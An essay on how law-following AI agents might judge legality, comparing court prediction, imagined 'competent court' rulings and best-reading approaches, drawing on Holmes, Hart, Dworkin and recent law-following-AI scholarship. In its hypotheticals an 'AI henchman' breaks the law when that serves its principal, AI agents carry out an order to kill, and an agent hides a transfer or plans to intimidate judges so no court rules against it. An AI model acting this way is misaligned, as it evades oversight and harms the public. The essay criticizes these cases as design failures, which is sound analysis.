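# Asking how a competent court would rule: imagined adjudication as a test of legality for AI

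## Predicting courts, and the legal duties no court hears

Counterfactual adjudication tests whether an action is lawful by asking how a competent court would rule if somebody properly presented the question to it. If that court would rule against the action, the action counts as unlawful, whether or not any court ever hears the case. The test corrects a simpler one, the court-prediction standard, under which an action counts as unlawful if an actual court is likely to rule it so. Lawyers have argued about the simpler idea since the 1890s. It has come up again because companies now build AI agents (software that acts through a computer instead of only producing text), and some legal scholars want those agents to refuse to break the law. To do that, an agent needs some way of telling, before it acts, what the law requires.

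### Law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to follow the law. They consider agents that can do whatever a human expert can do at a computer, and they compare two designs for an agent that is loyal to its principal, the person it works for. A law-following AI carries out its principal's instructions but refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out legal ones. An "AI henchman" is just as loyal but treats the law only as a source of possible penalties, so it breaks the law whenever doing so serves the principal and the risk seems worth taking. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and don't propose perfect obedience to every statute. They think the case for law-following AI is strongest where agents exercise government power.

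Government is singled out because courts restrain officials less than they restrain everyone else. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points to the many doctrines that protect the government and its employees from liability even for lawless acts. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), which came out of a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, adds that officials may be pardoned and that damages are paid from public funds, not officials' own money. Human officials still have some fear of prison and lawsuits, but an AI agent has none by default, so its designers have to build the restraint in.

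Earlier writers mostly assumed that engineers would have to translate statutes into computer code. Language models can read statutes and cases directly. But two good lawyers can read the same statute and disagree, so someone has to decide what the agent should do in such cases. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider field of designing AI systems around legal rules and methods. It lists the choice of interpretive method, such as textualism, originalism or purposivism, among the decisions that designers face. Lawyers have long disagreed about which of these methods is right, and a designer might well prefer an approach that does not require choosing among them.

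### Holmes and the bad man

Predicting courts looks like such a method. The idea comes from Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts and later a justice of the US Supreme Court. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Holmes argued that people pay lawyers to predict what courts will do. The state uses force to back its courts' judgments, and people want to know when they risk having that force used against them. A lawyer stating a case leaves out the white hat his client wore when he made the contract, because the hat will not affect what the court does.

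Holmes went on to define a legal duty as "nothing but a prediction" that a person who does or omits certain things will suffer for it by judgment of a court. To keep morals out of the analysis, he told his readers to look at the law as a "bad man" would, someone who has no interest in right and wrong but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. The bad man wants to know what the courts of Massachusetts or England are likely to do in fact, not what textbooks deduce from first principles, and Holmes said he was much of the same mind. On this view, my duty to keep a contract is only a prediction that I will pay damages if I break it. *The Descending Trail* (Alschuler, 1997) calls this Holmes's "prediction theory of law". Holmes denied that the theory was cynical. He called the law a deposit of a people's moral life, and he asked for indifference to morals only while learning what the law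 is.

Holmes did not directly address duties that no court will ever enforce, but he objected to theories on which a duty exists apart from the consequences of breaching it. He also said that a statute so unpopular that people would rise against it would be empty words, because nobody could enforce it. He borrowed an example from a colleague, who thought that Germans would revolt if two cents were added to the price of a glass of beer. Holmes was thinking of riots rather than court procedure, but the same reasoning applies to duties that no court will enforce, since on his account it is hard to see what remains of a duty without enforcement.

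Holmes's theory that law is a prediction of what courts will do has had many critics, of whom H.L.A. Hart is the best known. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge the criticism but argue that, even if Holmes was wrong about the nature of law, someone who is unsure what the law requires may be justified in using a prediction of the courts to decide how to act. This claim is much weaker than Holmes's, but it is enough for a designer of AI agents.

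### Why tie an agent to predicted rulings

Instead of predicting courts, an agent could study the legal materials and act on its own conclusion. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that this conclusion might be radically unorthodox, and that an agent ready to act on it could threaten the stability of the legal order. Suppose an agent at the US Treasury studies the founding-era sources and decides that paper money is unconstitutional. The argument has some merit, but an agent that acted on it would stop making payments. An agent that predicted courts would recognize that no court will agree, and would keep making them. A second worry is that the agent may find the law indeterminate. If the legal materials don't settle the question, its own reading gives it nothing to act on.

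A predicted ruling helps in both situations because it ties the agent to an existing human source of authority instead of to its own theories. Courts also settle disputes where the law is controversial or indeterminate, so the agent can often predict a ruling even where there is no clear right answer. O'Keefe and colleagues add that most American lawyers accept the courts' authority to say what the law is, and that conscientious people give weight to judicial interpretations even when no judgment binds them personally. Departmentalists, who hold that each branch of government may interpret the Constitution for itself, reject judicial supremacy. O'Keefe and colleagues note this disagreement but do not try to resolve it.

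They also raise a practical need to distinguish an agent making a good-faith effort to follow a reasonable interpretation from one rationalizing what it was told to do. A prediction helps, at least in principle, because outsiders can check it against what the courts later decide more easily than they can audit a sincere reading of a statute.

Still, it is slightly odd that O'Keefe and colleagues find the bad man's test intuitively appealing. They want a law-following agent to behave like someone who accepts the law as imposing obligations, and elsewhere in the article the bad man is the model for the AI *henchman*. This mismatch becomes a problem when no court will rule. It hardly matters where courts can be relied on to rule, because the conscientious agent and the bad man consult the same forecast, which is decent evidence of what the law requires.

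### Duties without a court

Courts will probably never rule on many of the rules that bind the executive branch of the US government. O'Keefe and colleagues call this perhaps the most important practical limitation of the predictive approach. They take the point from Trevor Morrison, a law professor who studied the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the part of the Justice Department that gives the executive branch binding legal advice. Columbia Law School's *The Role of Precedent in the Office of Legal Counsel Examined* (2010) quotes him as saying that many of the issues OLC addresses are "unlikely ever to come before a court in justiciable form", so its opinions are often the final word. A question is justiciable if the rules on who may sue, when and about what allow a court to decide it.

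An official, or an official's AI agent, also cannot write to a court and ask how it would rule. In 1793 Thomas Jefferson, on President Washington's behalf, asked the Supreme Court about American treaty obligations in the war between Britain and France. The justices declined to answer. Federal courts decide disputes between parties, and several doctrines limit which disputes they will take.

*Standing* is the requirement that a person who sues has suffered a concrete injury of their own, which the defendant caused and a ruling could remedy. In *United States et al. v. Richardson* (1974), a taxpayer challenged a statute that let the Central Intelligence Agency account for its spending solely on its director's certificate. He argued that the statute violated the Constitution, which requires a regular statement and account of public money. The Supreme Court held that he lacked standing because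 he shared his grievance with every other member of the public. It acknowledged the objection that "if respondent is not permitted to litigate this issue, no one can do so", but said that the lack of anyone who could sue supported the view that the matter belonged to Congress and the political process.

*Immunity* protects a person or a government from suit or prosecution, even if their conduct was unlawful. Under the *political question doctrine*, judges decline to decide matters that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president, or for which they have no workable legal standard. A judge has not found the government's conduct legal in any of these situations.

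O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical about immunity. In 2032, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a military team of AI agents to kill her opponent, and the team hacks his campaign bus and drives it off a bridge. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that presidents are absolutely immune from criminal prosecution for conduct within their exclusive constitutional authority. The dissenting justices thought this immunity could cover military orders, but other lawyers disagree. The order would be illegal under either reading, because the killing would be murder and would violate the laws of war. A soldier who received the order would have a duty to disobey it.

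The court-prediction standard works reasonably well here when the soldiers are human. The president may be beyond the courts' reach, but the soldiers are not, so predicting how a court would treat them gives the right answer. Replacing them with AI agents removes those defendants. Current law imposes duties on persons, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan point out that AI agents are not persons and that nobody can meaningfully punish them. A prosecutor might still charge the people who built or deployed the system, if they knew enough. But an AI agent predicting who will be convicted for what it is about to do could correctly conclude that perhaps nobody will be.

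Government lawyers faced this problem long before AI systems did. In *Principles to Guide the Office of Legal Counsel*, nineteen former OLC lawyers (Dellinger, Johnsen, Moss and colleagues, 2004) wrote that the president's legal obligations go beyond those a court can enforce. They rejected equating "lawful" with "likely to escape judicial condemnation" because doing so would appear to condone unlawful action as long as the president could get away with it. In their view, lawyers need to take more care when there is no threat of litigation. They were describing how the office should work, which is probably not how it has always worked. But they based their account largely on long practice under administrations of both parties, and it makes little sense unless law exists even where there is no prospect of a judgment. Johnsen (2007), one of the nineteen and a former acting head of the office,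 later observed that there may be no party who ever has standing to challenge even a *clearly* unlawful government act.

The same lawyers noticed that the gap extends beyond barred suits. On some questions of war and national security, courts hear the case but defer so heavily to the executive that the government will nearly always win. A forecast of the result then mostly reflects that deference and is weak evidence of whether the action was lawful.

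### The spending case

Suppose a federal agency keeps its money in several accounts, and a statute forbids any "transfer exceeding $50 million in a fiscal year" out of the one for disaster relief. An AI agent that runs the agency's payments has already moved $30 million out of that account this year, and an official now tells it to move another $30 million. The new transfer breaks the limit if the limit applies to the year's total, but not if it applies to each transfer separately. The wording leaves room for argument, though most readers would probably say it means the total.

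May the agent make the transfer if nobody can take the matter to court? In this version of the example, the transfer takes no promised money from any grant recipient or contractor, and taxpayers have only the kind of grievance that failed in *Richardson*. No state, legislator or auditor has a right of action, and no prosecutor can bring a charge.

Real disputes are seldom as clean as this, but the stipulation is plausible. In 2025 organizations sued over the administration's freeze on foreign aid, and they were about as well placed to sue as anyone could be. Public Citizen (2025), writing from the plaintiffs' side, describes them as recipients of the grants and contracts. The litigation came to involve $10.5 billion, of which the administration had proposed to cancel $4 billion. In September of that year, in *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy*, the Supreme Court suspended a lower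 court's injunction against the government. It found that the government had made a sufficient showing, at that early stage, that the Impoundment Control Act, which governs the withholding of money Congress has appropriated, precluded the plaintiffs' suit to enforce the appropriations. The order gave only a preliminary view, concerned a statutory bar and not standing, and did not rule out suits by everyone else. Still, if people who were expecting the money can be barred from suing, it is easy to imagine a transfer that no one can challenge.

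Taken literally, the court-prediction standard goes wrong on the spending case in one of two ways, depending on what exactly the agent predicts.

Suppose the agent predicts whether a court will in fact rule against the transfer. That probability is the chance that a court reaches the question, multiplied by the chance that it then rules against the transfer. The first factor is zero by stipulation, so the product is zero whatever the second factor is, and the agent treats the transfer as lawful. It would get the same result if the official told it to move $5 billion in one go, which breaks the limit on any reading. If somebody sued anyway, the court would dismiss the case and the agency would "win", and an agent forecasting winners would record the dismissal as further evidence that the transfer was lawful.

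Nearly the same result follows without the stipulation. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a court reaches the question and a 95% chance that it then rules against the agency. The chance of an adverse ruling is just under 1%, too low to count as "likely" on any sensible threshold. Perversely, an agent applying this standard could also reason like a henchman and make its conduct lawful by ensuring that nobody is in a position to complain. It could, for instance, take the money from an account with no identifiable beneficiaries or keep the transfer quiet.

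Suppose instead that the agent predicts how a court will rule *given that* one rules at all. This is closer to what a lawyer usually means by a prediction, and in the 1% example it gives 95%, which seems right. In the spending case, the prediction is undefined because no court will rule. The probability of an adverse ruling given a ruling is the probability of an adverse ruling divided by the probability of any ruling, which here is zero over zero.

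When the test gives no answer, the agent must still decide whether to follow its instruction. If it proceeds by default, the first failure returns. If it refuses by default, it will refuse much ordinary government work, most of it legal, because courts never review most of what an agency does. Its designers could tell it to follow OLC where no court would rule, and often that would be sensible, but OLC answers to the attorney general and the president, whose orders the agent may be there to check. Otherwise the agent must rely on its own reading of the statute, which brings back the risk of unorthodox conclusions that made predicting courts attractive.

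## The repair: ask how a competent court would rule

The court-prediction standard fails on the spending case because it makes legality depend on whether a lawsuit happens. Counterfactual adjudication removes that dependence, but nobody seems to have defended it at length. O'Keefe and colleagues come closest in the research agenda at the end of *Law-Following AI*, where they briefly suggest that an agent may sometimes need to predict how "an appropriate court would rule". They don't say what makes a court appropriate, so anyone using the idea has to work that out.

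### What the standard has to specify

Written out in full, the standard looks like this:

> An action is unlawful if court C, with judges J, power D to hear the case and record E, would rule it unlawful if asked.

If that court would not rule against the action, the action counts as lawful.

How a competent court would rule is a counterfactual question, so it makes sense even when no court will ever rule, whereas a forecast of how a court will rule, given that one does, is then undefined. An engineer can likewise ask how a bridge would hold up under a truck twice as heavy as any that will ever cross it.

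The two questions can also have different answers when a ruling is merely unlikely. In the earlier example, the agency had a 95% chance of losing if a court reached the question. Perhaps a court would reach it only if the case went to a judge so hostile to the agency that he stretched the rules on standing to hear it. Such a judge would probably rule against the agency whatever the statute says, so the 95% partly measures his hostility. Under counterfactual adjudication, the designer picks the court before asking the question, so it no longer matters what kind of judge would have stretched the rules to take the case.

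C is the forum. The workshop proceedings that Lawfare published are no more specific about it than O'Keefe and colleagues, and speak of predicting "what some court(s) will do". The choice of court matters because courts in two states may read the same contract term differently, and a trial judge has to follow precedents that the Supreme Court can overrule. Naming the court also doesn't settle how it decides. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog run by law professors, discusses whether lower courts should try to predict the decisions of the courts above them. Chief Justice Roberts forcefully defended this approach during argument in *Hughes v. United States*, but according to the post, informed opinion has generally wanted lower courts to apply the law as it stands. If C is a trial court that shares Roberts's view, the agent has to predict how that court would predict a higher court's decision.

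J stands for the judges. They might be the people who now sit on C, a typical panel, or imaginary judges with qualities the designer chooses. Calling them reasonable isn't enough. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) deals with a similar problem in AI systems that follow written rules. It counts a strategy of interpretation as reasonable if it relies on the text, has some legal or practical support, and uses consistent reasoning. If reasonable interpreters still reach a wide range of conclusions, either the rules or the limits on acceptable strategies are probably under-specified. The paper's remedies are to narrow the strategies or rewrite the rules, but only the first is open to a designer, who can narrow J but can't rewrite an act of Congress.

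D is the court's power to hear the case, which covers the rules on who may sue, immunity and the orders the court may make. If D keeps its real-world value in the spending case, the imagined court dismisses the suit, as a real one would. So the designer has to give the court the power to reach the merits. This is an *idealization*, a stipulated difference between the imagined court and real ones. D also has to specify what the court can do about the transfer, because courts seldom declare conduct unlawful in the abstract. They convict people, award damages or set aside an agency's decision. A court that could only convict would need proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and might acquit an official over a transfer that another court would readily set aside.

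The record, E, is what the court has in front of it. The agency's full ledger shows $60 million leaving the disaster-relief account in one year, while the papers for the new transfer alone show $30 million, which is under the limit on either reading of the statute. The same judges with the same powers could easily rule differently on these two records. Until a designer has fixed all four parameters, there is no definite ruling for the agent to predict.

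### Two meanings of "competent" and "properly presented"

The short version of the test is how a competent court would rule if somebody properly presented the question. This seems to fill in most of what is missing, but "competent court" and "properly presented" are both ambiguous.

Lawyers call a court competent when it has jurisdiction, but in ordinary speech a competent judge is one who judges well. A bankruptcy judge may understand federal spending law perfectly and still have no power over the transfer, while a judge who clearly has jurisdiction may not read the briefs.

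"Properly presented" has the same problem. It can mean that the right party filed the right claim in the right court on time, or that able lawyers put the relevant facts and authorities before the judges. The taxpayer in *Richardson* would have lacked standing even with the best lawyers in the country, while a contractor with undisputed standing can lose because a lawyer missed the controlling precedent.

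The repair needs both meanings of each phrase. The imagined court can't reach the merits without jurisdiction and correct procedure, and there is little reason to care what it decides unless the judges are skilled and the case is well argued. For example, we wouldn't want an agent to treat a transfer as lawful because the imagined plaintiff had a bad lawyer.

The meanings of "competent" are easy to confuse, and one is harder to define than the other. Existing rules usually make it fairly clear whether a court has jurisdiction. (In the spending case no court does, so the designer has to stipulate that one does.) No rule specifies how good the judges and lawyers should be. If they are average, the agent will repeat the mistakes that average judges and lawyers make, but if they are flawless, the court no longer resembles any real one, and critics can object that it is only another name for the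 best reading of the law.

### The case for the repair

The repair is attractive mainly because it covers duties that nobody litigates. In the campaign-bus hypothetical, a court with the power to reach the merits would call the killing murder. An agent using the repaired test can recognize this without finding a human defendant whom a real court would convict.

The odds of being caught also stop mattering, and hiding the transfer no longer changes the answer, because the question is already before the imagined court. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, gives this approach some support. He describes a startup founder who hands market research, product design and fundraising to a team of AI agents. The agents scrape websites, perhaps against the sites' terms of service, and write glowing forecasts that may amount to fraud. Kolt argues that such agents in practice either comply with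 the law or violate it, whatever their legal status and prospects of liability. If he is right, a test of compliance should ignore the prospects of liability, as the repaired test does.

A third advantage is that the agent still defers to a human institution. According to the workshop proceedings, one advantage of law over morality is that law has established processes for resolving disputes about what it requires. Nay (2022), in *Law Informs Code*, similarly describes law as grounded in "verifiable resolutions", which come ultimately from court opinions or, failing that, from legal experts. The repair tries to extend this benefit to disputes that the courts will never resolve.

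Nobody can check an imagined ruling against a real one, and it has no authority of its own. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the president can issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch, and they ask whether requiring agents that sometimes refuse to follow them would intrude on that power. A real court order would give an agent a strong answer, much stronger than its own estimate of what a court would order. Still, the estimate has to fit how judges actually reason, and that would be enough to stop the Treasury agent that thinks paper money is unconstitutional. Kolt adds that AI systems can already write opinions like those of judges. If courts come to rely on these systems, a designer who wants a human reference point will have to specify human judges in J.

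Finally, the imagined court, like a real one, may have an answer where the legal materials alone do not. Legal realists claim that judges inevitably make law, because there is never quite enough existing law to decide every case. Stephen Sachs, a law professor at Harvard, describes this argument in *Finding Law* but opposes it. If the realists are right, an agent that finds a gap in the statute can ask how judges would fill it. Courts also have rules for deciding a case when the arguments are evenly balanced. For example, a plaintiff who fails to carry the burden of proof loses.

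I would not put too much weight on this advantage. If the agency wins on the burden of proof, that means only that nobody showed the transfer was unlawful. Where the law leaves the question open, equally good judges may disagree, so there is no fact about how the court would rule, only a probability. The designer then has to replace "would rule" with "would probably rule" and decide how probable is enough. O'Keefe and colleagues think an agent should sometimes be able to take actions that it predicts may be unlawful, at least under some laws, but they don't propose a threshold.

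### Influences the agent may not count

O'Keefe and colleagues have already taken the first step toward an idealized court by limiting what an agent may assume about its own ability to influence a case. They would not want it to consider that it could bribe or intimidate judges or jurors, illegally hide evidence, commit perjury, or persuade the president to pardon it. They write that such things may sway the outcome but do not seem to bear on whether the conduct is actually legal.

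Without these exclusions, the law would constrain the most capable agents least, because a capable agent could make almost anything lawful. An agent that planned to threaten the judge could correctly predict that no court would rule against the transfer, and the transfer would then be lawful by the agent's own test.

Most of the barred influences corrupt one of the parameters. Bribery and intimidation corrupt the judges, while perjury and hidden evidence corrupt the record. A pardon corrupts neither. It can spare someone punishment, but it doesn't make unlawful conduct lawful. It belongs on the list only if the agent is predicting what will happen to people, as Holmes's bad man does. Under the repair, only the court's ruling counts, so pardons need no special exclusion.

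O'Keefe and colleagues use *Erie* predictions to show that constrained predictions are possible. In an *Erie* prediction, a federal court estimates how a state's highest court would decide an unsettled question of state law. Clerkin (2021) explains in *Predicated Predictions* that the federal court occasionally concludes that the state court would depart from its own past decisions. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow Sachs's remark that the federal court must not base its estimate on the fact that the swing justice is easily bribed.

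Sachs made the point more sharply at a February 2025 event, recorded in Catholic University of America's *Erie and the Nature of Law transcript*. He imagined that one party had much more money than the other, so a bribe would probably decide the case. He said a federal court in 1920s Chicago was not supposed to ask which side Al Capone preferred, even though state judges who feared for their families would have ruled for that side. He also said that federal courts do not guess whether the legislature is about to change the law.

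Sachs called *Erie* predictions "a very strange beast" and wasn't trying to improve them. He took the exclusions as evidence that federal courts don't really follow the predictive approach. He thinks there is law for judges to find, and that they can get it wrong, much as a magazine's copy editors can get grammar wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude more mildly that an agent may predict how courts will rule as long as it leaves out certain influences, so they need a way to tell which ones.

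Predictive accuracy can't determine which factors should count, because knowing about a bribe can improve a forecast just as knowing about a precedent can. *Judicial Analytics and the Great Transformation of American Law* makes this point about statistical models of judges, noting that a highly predictive model would include both factors that should affect the predicted outcome and factors that should not. It separates the two using the principle that people can be morally assessed only for what they control. The consequences of a person's choices may therefore count, but traits the person can't change may not. This may work for a defendant's age or race, but it doesn't work for O'Keefe and colleagues' list, because offering a bribe is a choice within the agent's control.

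If the designer barred only *illegal* influences, such as bribery, intimidation and perjury, the agent would have to know what is illegal before it could apply its test of illegality. This is harmless with bribery, because nobody doubts that it is illegal, but less harmless if the agency wants to withhold documents under a disputed claim of privilege. The rule would also allow influences that break no law, such as a judge's bad mood and, usually, a request for a presidential pardon or an amendment to a statute by Congress.

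The remaining reason, which O'Keefe and colleagues themselves give, is that the barred influences don't bear on whether the conduct is legal. To apply it, the agent needs at least a partial view of what does bear on legality. Under nearly every theory of law, the statute's text and the precedents are relevant and the judge's debts are not, so a designer can bar bribery without choosing between textualism and its rivals.

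It is harder to decide whether to bar other influences. A judge may rule narrowly because she expects the executive to ignore a broader order. Some lawyers would call this prudence, and others would say it is uncomfortably close to fearing Capone. A judge's commitment to textualism also helps predict her rulings, but textualists and purposivists disagree about whether it brings those rulings closer to the law. A designer can keep adding to the list of barred influences, but each contested addition requires more of the legal theory that predicting courts was supposed to avoid.

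### The spending case under the repaired test

The payments agent can now imagine a suit over the second $30 million. Someone has the right to bring it, the court can reach the merits, the ledger shows both transfers, and nobody has bribed or threatened anyone. The judges have to interpret "transfer exceeding $50 million in a fiscal year". The agency argues that "transfer" is singular and that neither transfer exceeds $50 million. The challenger replies that the words "in a fiscal year" add nothing unless the limit applies to the year's total, and that under the agency's reading, the agency could empty the account $50 million at a time.

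The challenger has the better argument, and most judges would probably agree. So the agent should predict an adverse ruling and refuse the instruction. It should refuse the $5 billion transfer with much more confidence. The court-prediction standard could not produce either of these sensible results.

But this court is still only a sketch. The designer has yet to decide:

- Which court hears the case, and which precedents it must follow. An appeals court may already have read a similar limit as applying to each transfer separately. A trial court below it would have to follow that reading, but the Supreme Court would not.
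- Who the imaginary plaintiff is, and what they want. A grant recipient asking for money and a legislator asking for a declaration would bring different claims.
- How the judges interpret statutes, and how much weight they give to the agency's own view.
- What the record contains besides the ledger. The agency might have applied the limit to each transfer for twenty years, and reported this to Congress every year without objection.
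- When the court rules. Congress may be about to raise the limit, which Sachs's remark about legislatures suggests the agent should ignore.
- How likely an adverse ruling must be before the agent refuses.

These choices can reverse the result. A trial court bound by the unfavorable precedent, with twenty years of agency reports in front of it, would probably allow the transfer. The Supreme Court, with only the statute and the ledger, would probably forbid it. Both could be competent courts with the question properly presented to them.

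## The rival view: follow the best reading of the law

Counterfactual adjudication can give different answers for different imagined courts, so the designer has to pick one. The best-interpretation standard avoids that choice. An action is unlawful if the best reading of the legal materials prohibits it, regardless of how any court would rule. Those materials include statutes, constitutions and past decisions. Judges are good at reading law, so their rulings are good evidence of what it requires, but they aren't conclusive because judges sometimes get the law wrong.

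The case for this view comes mostly from three legal theorists, H.L.A. Hart, Ronald Dworkin and Stephen Sachs. They disagree about much, including whether morality helps determine what the law is, but all three deny that the law is simply whatever a court will say.

### Hart's scorer

Hart used the example of a game in *The Concept of Law* (1961), in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, to argue that the law is not just whatever the Supreme Court says it is, even though nobody can appeal the Court's decisions.

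When people play cricket without an official scorer, each player keeps count by applying the scoring rule, and they usually agree. Appointing a scorer whose rulings are final settles disputes quickly, and the players' own counts no longer affect the result. The scoring rule stays the same, though, and the scorer's job is to apply it. If he is drunk or makes an honest mistake, he may record a run when the batsman never moved, and that run counts even though he was wrong to record it. The players could add an appeal to a second scorer, but appeals have to end somewhere, and whoever decides the last one will also be fallible.

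Hart compares this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. The scorer can't make a mistake, and the players can only predict his rulings. People who say the law is whatever the judges say are describing scorer's discretion. In Hart's view, real legal systems are like ordinary cricket. Judges take office under rules that already exist, such as the rule that acts of Congress are law, and they regard a colleague who ignores those rules as mistaken even when nobody can reverse her decision.

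He also noticed that if a player's count differs from the scorer's, it would be absurd to call her count a failed prediction, because she was doing the same job as the scorer, without the authority. An AI agent reading the spending statute is in her position, and it can be right when a court is wrong.

Hart acknowledged that the analogy is imperfect. Unlike a scorer's ruling, a court's ruling can change the rules for later cases by becoming a precedent, and courts have much more room to make law where a rule is vague. If judges ignored the rules often enough and everyone went along with it, the legal system would turn into scorer's discretion. Hart replied that this could happen to any set of rules, and that the possibility doesn't show it has happened.

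Counterfactual adjudication replaces the real court with an imagined one. The designer can stipulate that the judges are sober and have not been bribed, but they can still make mistakes. Suppose they would allow the transfer only because they follow an old precedent that misquoted the statute. Under counterfactual adjudication, the transfer is then lawful. Under the best-interpretation standard, the judges have made a mistake that the agent has no reason to copy, unless the law itself gives mistaken precedents enough weight to settle the matter.

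Hart's more basic objection to defining law by what courts decide is that courts are themselves created by law. In a community that understood decisions and predictions but had no concept of a rule, nobody could tell a judge's ruling from a stranger's opinion. A defender of the imagined court can accept this and use the court test only for duties like the limit on transfers, not for the rules that set up courts. Hart allowed that this kind of retreat is possible, but it requires the agent to read some law for itself before it can imagine a court.

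### The judge's own question

Holmes was advising people who wanted to know what a judge would do to them, but the judge needs different advice. Hart points out in *Persistent Questions*, the opening chapter of his book, that a judge who punishes someone takes the rule as her guide and the breach as her reason. A spectator might treat the rule as a sign that judges will probably punish people, but the judge can't use it that way. First Things' *What Is Law?* makes the same point by replacing Holmes's bad man with a "good judge", who wants to rule for the side with the better legal argument and gets no help from a forecast of her own ruling.

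Suppose the judge in the spending case believes that the transfer is unlawful if she will rule against the agency and lawful if she will rule for it. Either ruling would then be correct, so she still has no reason to choose one over the other.

Asking how a competent court would rule doesn't help a judge much, because her own court is the competent court. A trial judge can ask how higher courts would rule, but Supreme Court justices have no higher court to consider, so they have to read the law.

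For Hart, this explains why lawyers can predict how courts will rule. We can predict that a chess player will move her bishop diagonally because we know that she accepts the rule about bishops. Similarly, lawyers can often predict rulings because they know that judges treat statutes as standards they ought to follow.

Someone other than the judge, such as an AI agent, can still coherently predict how the judge will rule. Hart agreed that predictions have an important place in the law. Where a rule is vague, he wrote, a guarded prediction is often the most useful answer anyone can give. So his argument defeats Holmes's theory but not the weaker claim that O'Keefe and colleagues make.

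The rival view gives a reason not to stop at predicting how a court would rule. A law-following agent is supposed to refuse an unlawful order *because* it is unlawful. If someone asks the agent why the transfer is unlawful, "a court would say so" leaves open why the court would say so. To answer well, the agent has to mention the statute and the $30 million that has already left the account.

### Law that judges find

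If no court has ruled on a question, the agent may seem to have nothing to read. This is less of a problem with statutes, because Congress wrote them. But much of the common law has no such author, so many people conclude that judges must have made it.

Sachs disagrees. In the discussion recorded in Catholic University's *Erie and the Nature of Law*, he imagines a Texas statute that lets people settle certain disputes by a game of poker. A Texas court might have to declare that a party with three of a kind beat a party with two pair, but it wouldn't be making the rule that three of a kind wins. Nobody with authority over poker laid that rule down. Players share it as a convention, and a rule book is a good guide to it only because players use the book. Sachs thinks the common law can be a similar convention among lawyers and judges. In *Life After Erie* (2023), he quotes Francis Bacon's remark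 that a judge's office is to interpret law and not to make it, but he allows that a statute or constitution might also give judges the power to make law.

William Kamin, the law professor who interviewed Sachs at the event, objected that customs compete. A judge who picks one gives it legal force and eliminates the others, which looks a lot like making law. Sachs replied that judges can change legal custom in the same way that a fashion designer can change how everyone dresses without having any power to enact a dress code. Judges do have an extra power, because other courts follow their precedents. But in his view, precedent only makes a mistaken ruling harder to disagree with, since a later judge must find it wrong enough to outweigh the force of precedent, and doesn't make the ruling true.

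He also thinks that a state's judges can get their own state's law so wrong that federal courts should refuse to accept their reading. His example is *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964). South Carolina's trespass statute prohibited entering land after a warning, but the state's highest court applied it to two Black students who had entered a drugstore lawfully and refused to leave during a sit-in. The US Supreme Court reversed their convictions because nobody could have foreseen that reading. The decision rested on fair warning and left South Carolina free to use the new reading in future cases, so it only partly supports Sachs. Still, before the state court ruled, a person who read the statute would have understood her obligations better than one who correctly predicted the ruling.

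#### Unorthodox readings

An agent that believes courts can be wrong might decide that they are wrong and act on that conclusion. O'Keefe and colleagues have this worry about the Treasury agent that concludes paper money is unconstitutional.

Defenders usually reply that this agent misread the law because it looked at founding-era sources and ignored more than a century of precedent and practice, which are also legal materials. That reply works if the best reading gives those materials a lot of weight. Some originalists give them much less, and an agent that agreed with those originalists could reach the Treasury agent's conclusion without making a mistake by its own standards.

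A better reply separates what makes an action unlawful from how the agent should find out. An agent that disagrees with every court and nearly every lawyer has strong evidence that it has misread something, and should probably check its reading again. O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to be able to consult lawyers in hard cases, and an agent can do this under either standard. The agent would then be looking for the best reading, and would treat its own first opinion as one piece of evidence among several.

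Relying on courts doesn't guarantee orthodox results either. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that if a single district judge could change how every law-following agent interprets the law, the system would amplify that judge's personal legal philosophy. They suggest having randomly chosen panels of judges hear such disputes. But the same worry applies at least as strongly to an agent's own reading. If every federal agency runs its payments on copies of one model, that model's misreading of a statute immediately becomes government policy, and no other judge is likely to disagree. Defenders of the best-interpretation standard need something like an appeal to correct such misreadings, and it isn't obvious what that would be.

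### Fit and justification

So far, the best reading has been whatever a good lawyer would recognize as one. Dworkin tried to say what makes a reading best. He argued that an interpretation must *fit* the settled law, meaning that it makes sense of most existing statutes, decisions and legal practices. Among the interpretations that fit well enough, the best is the one that gives the settled law the strongest moral *justification*, and so shows it in its best light. Dworkin held that the principles found this way are already part of the law, even if no judge has stated them, so a person can have a legal right that no court has recognized.

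Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, cites an example from Dworkin's *Law's Empire* (1986). Mrs. McLoughlin suffered nervous shock when she saw her injured family in an English hospital, about two hours after a road accident. Earlier claimants who won damages for shock had been at the scene or had arrived within minutes. Those decisions fit two readings, one that limits damages to people at the scene and one that allows them whenever the shock was foreseeable. To choose between them, Dworkin's judge asks whether any principle justifies treating a mother at the hospital differently from a mother at the roadside.

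The payments agent could do the same with the transfer limit. Suppose Congress has used the phrase "in a fiscal year" in a dozen other spending statutes, and agencies have nearly always counted the year's total. Applying the limit to each transfer separately would fit that practice poorly. It would also be hard to justify, because the limit is presumably meant to let Congress decide how much disaster money goes to other purposes, and the agency could avoid it by splitting a payment in two. The agent reaches an answer without asking what a court would say.

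Many American judges would reject the second half of this method. A textualist doesn't think it is her job to find the morally best justification for a statute. The method also depends on someone's moral judgment. Caputo notes that when precedent supports several outcomes equally, judges choose among them by considering justice, policy or principle, and that AI models increasingly face the same kind of choice. He asks whose values should guide it. For an agent using Dworkin's method, the answer may well be the values its developer trained into it. This is a difficulty for O'Keefe and colleagues' argument that aligning AI to law is more legitimate than aligning it to values.

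A defender of the best-interpretation standard doesn't have to accept Dworkin's method, since a textualist also believes that some readings are better than others. Their disagreement doesn't show that neither is right, and they would agree in the spending case, where both would count the year's total.

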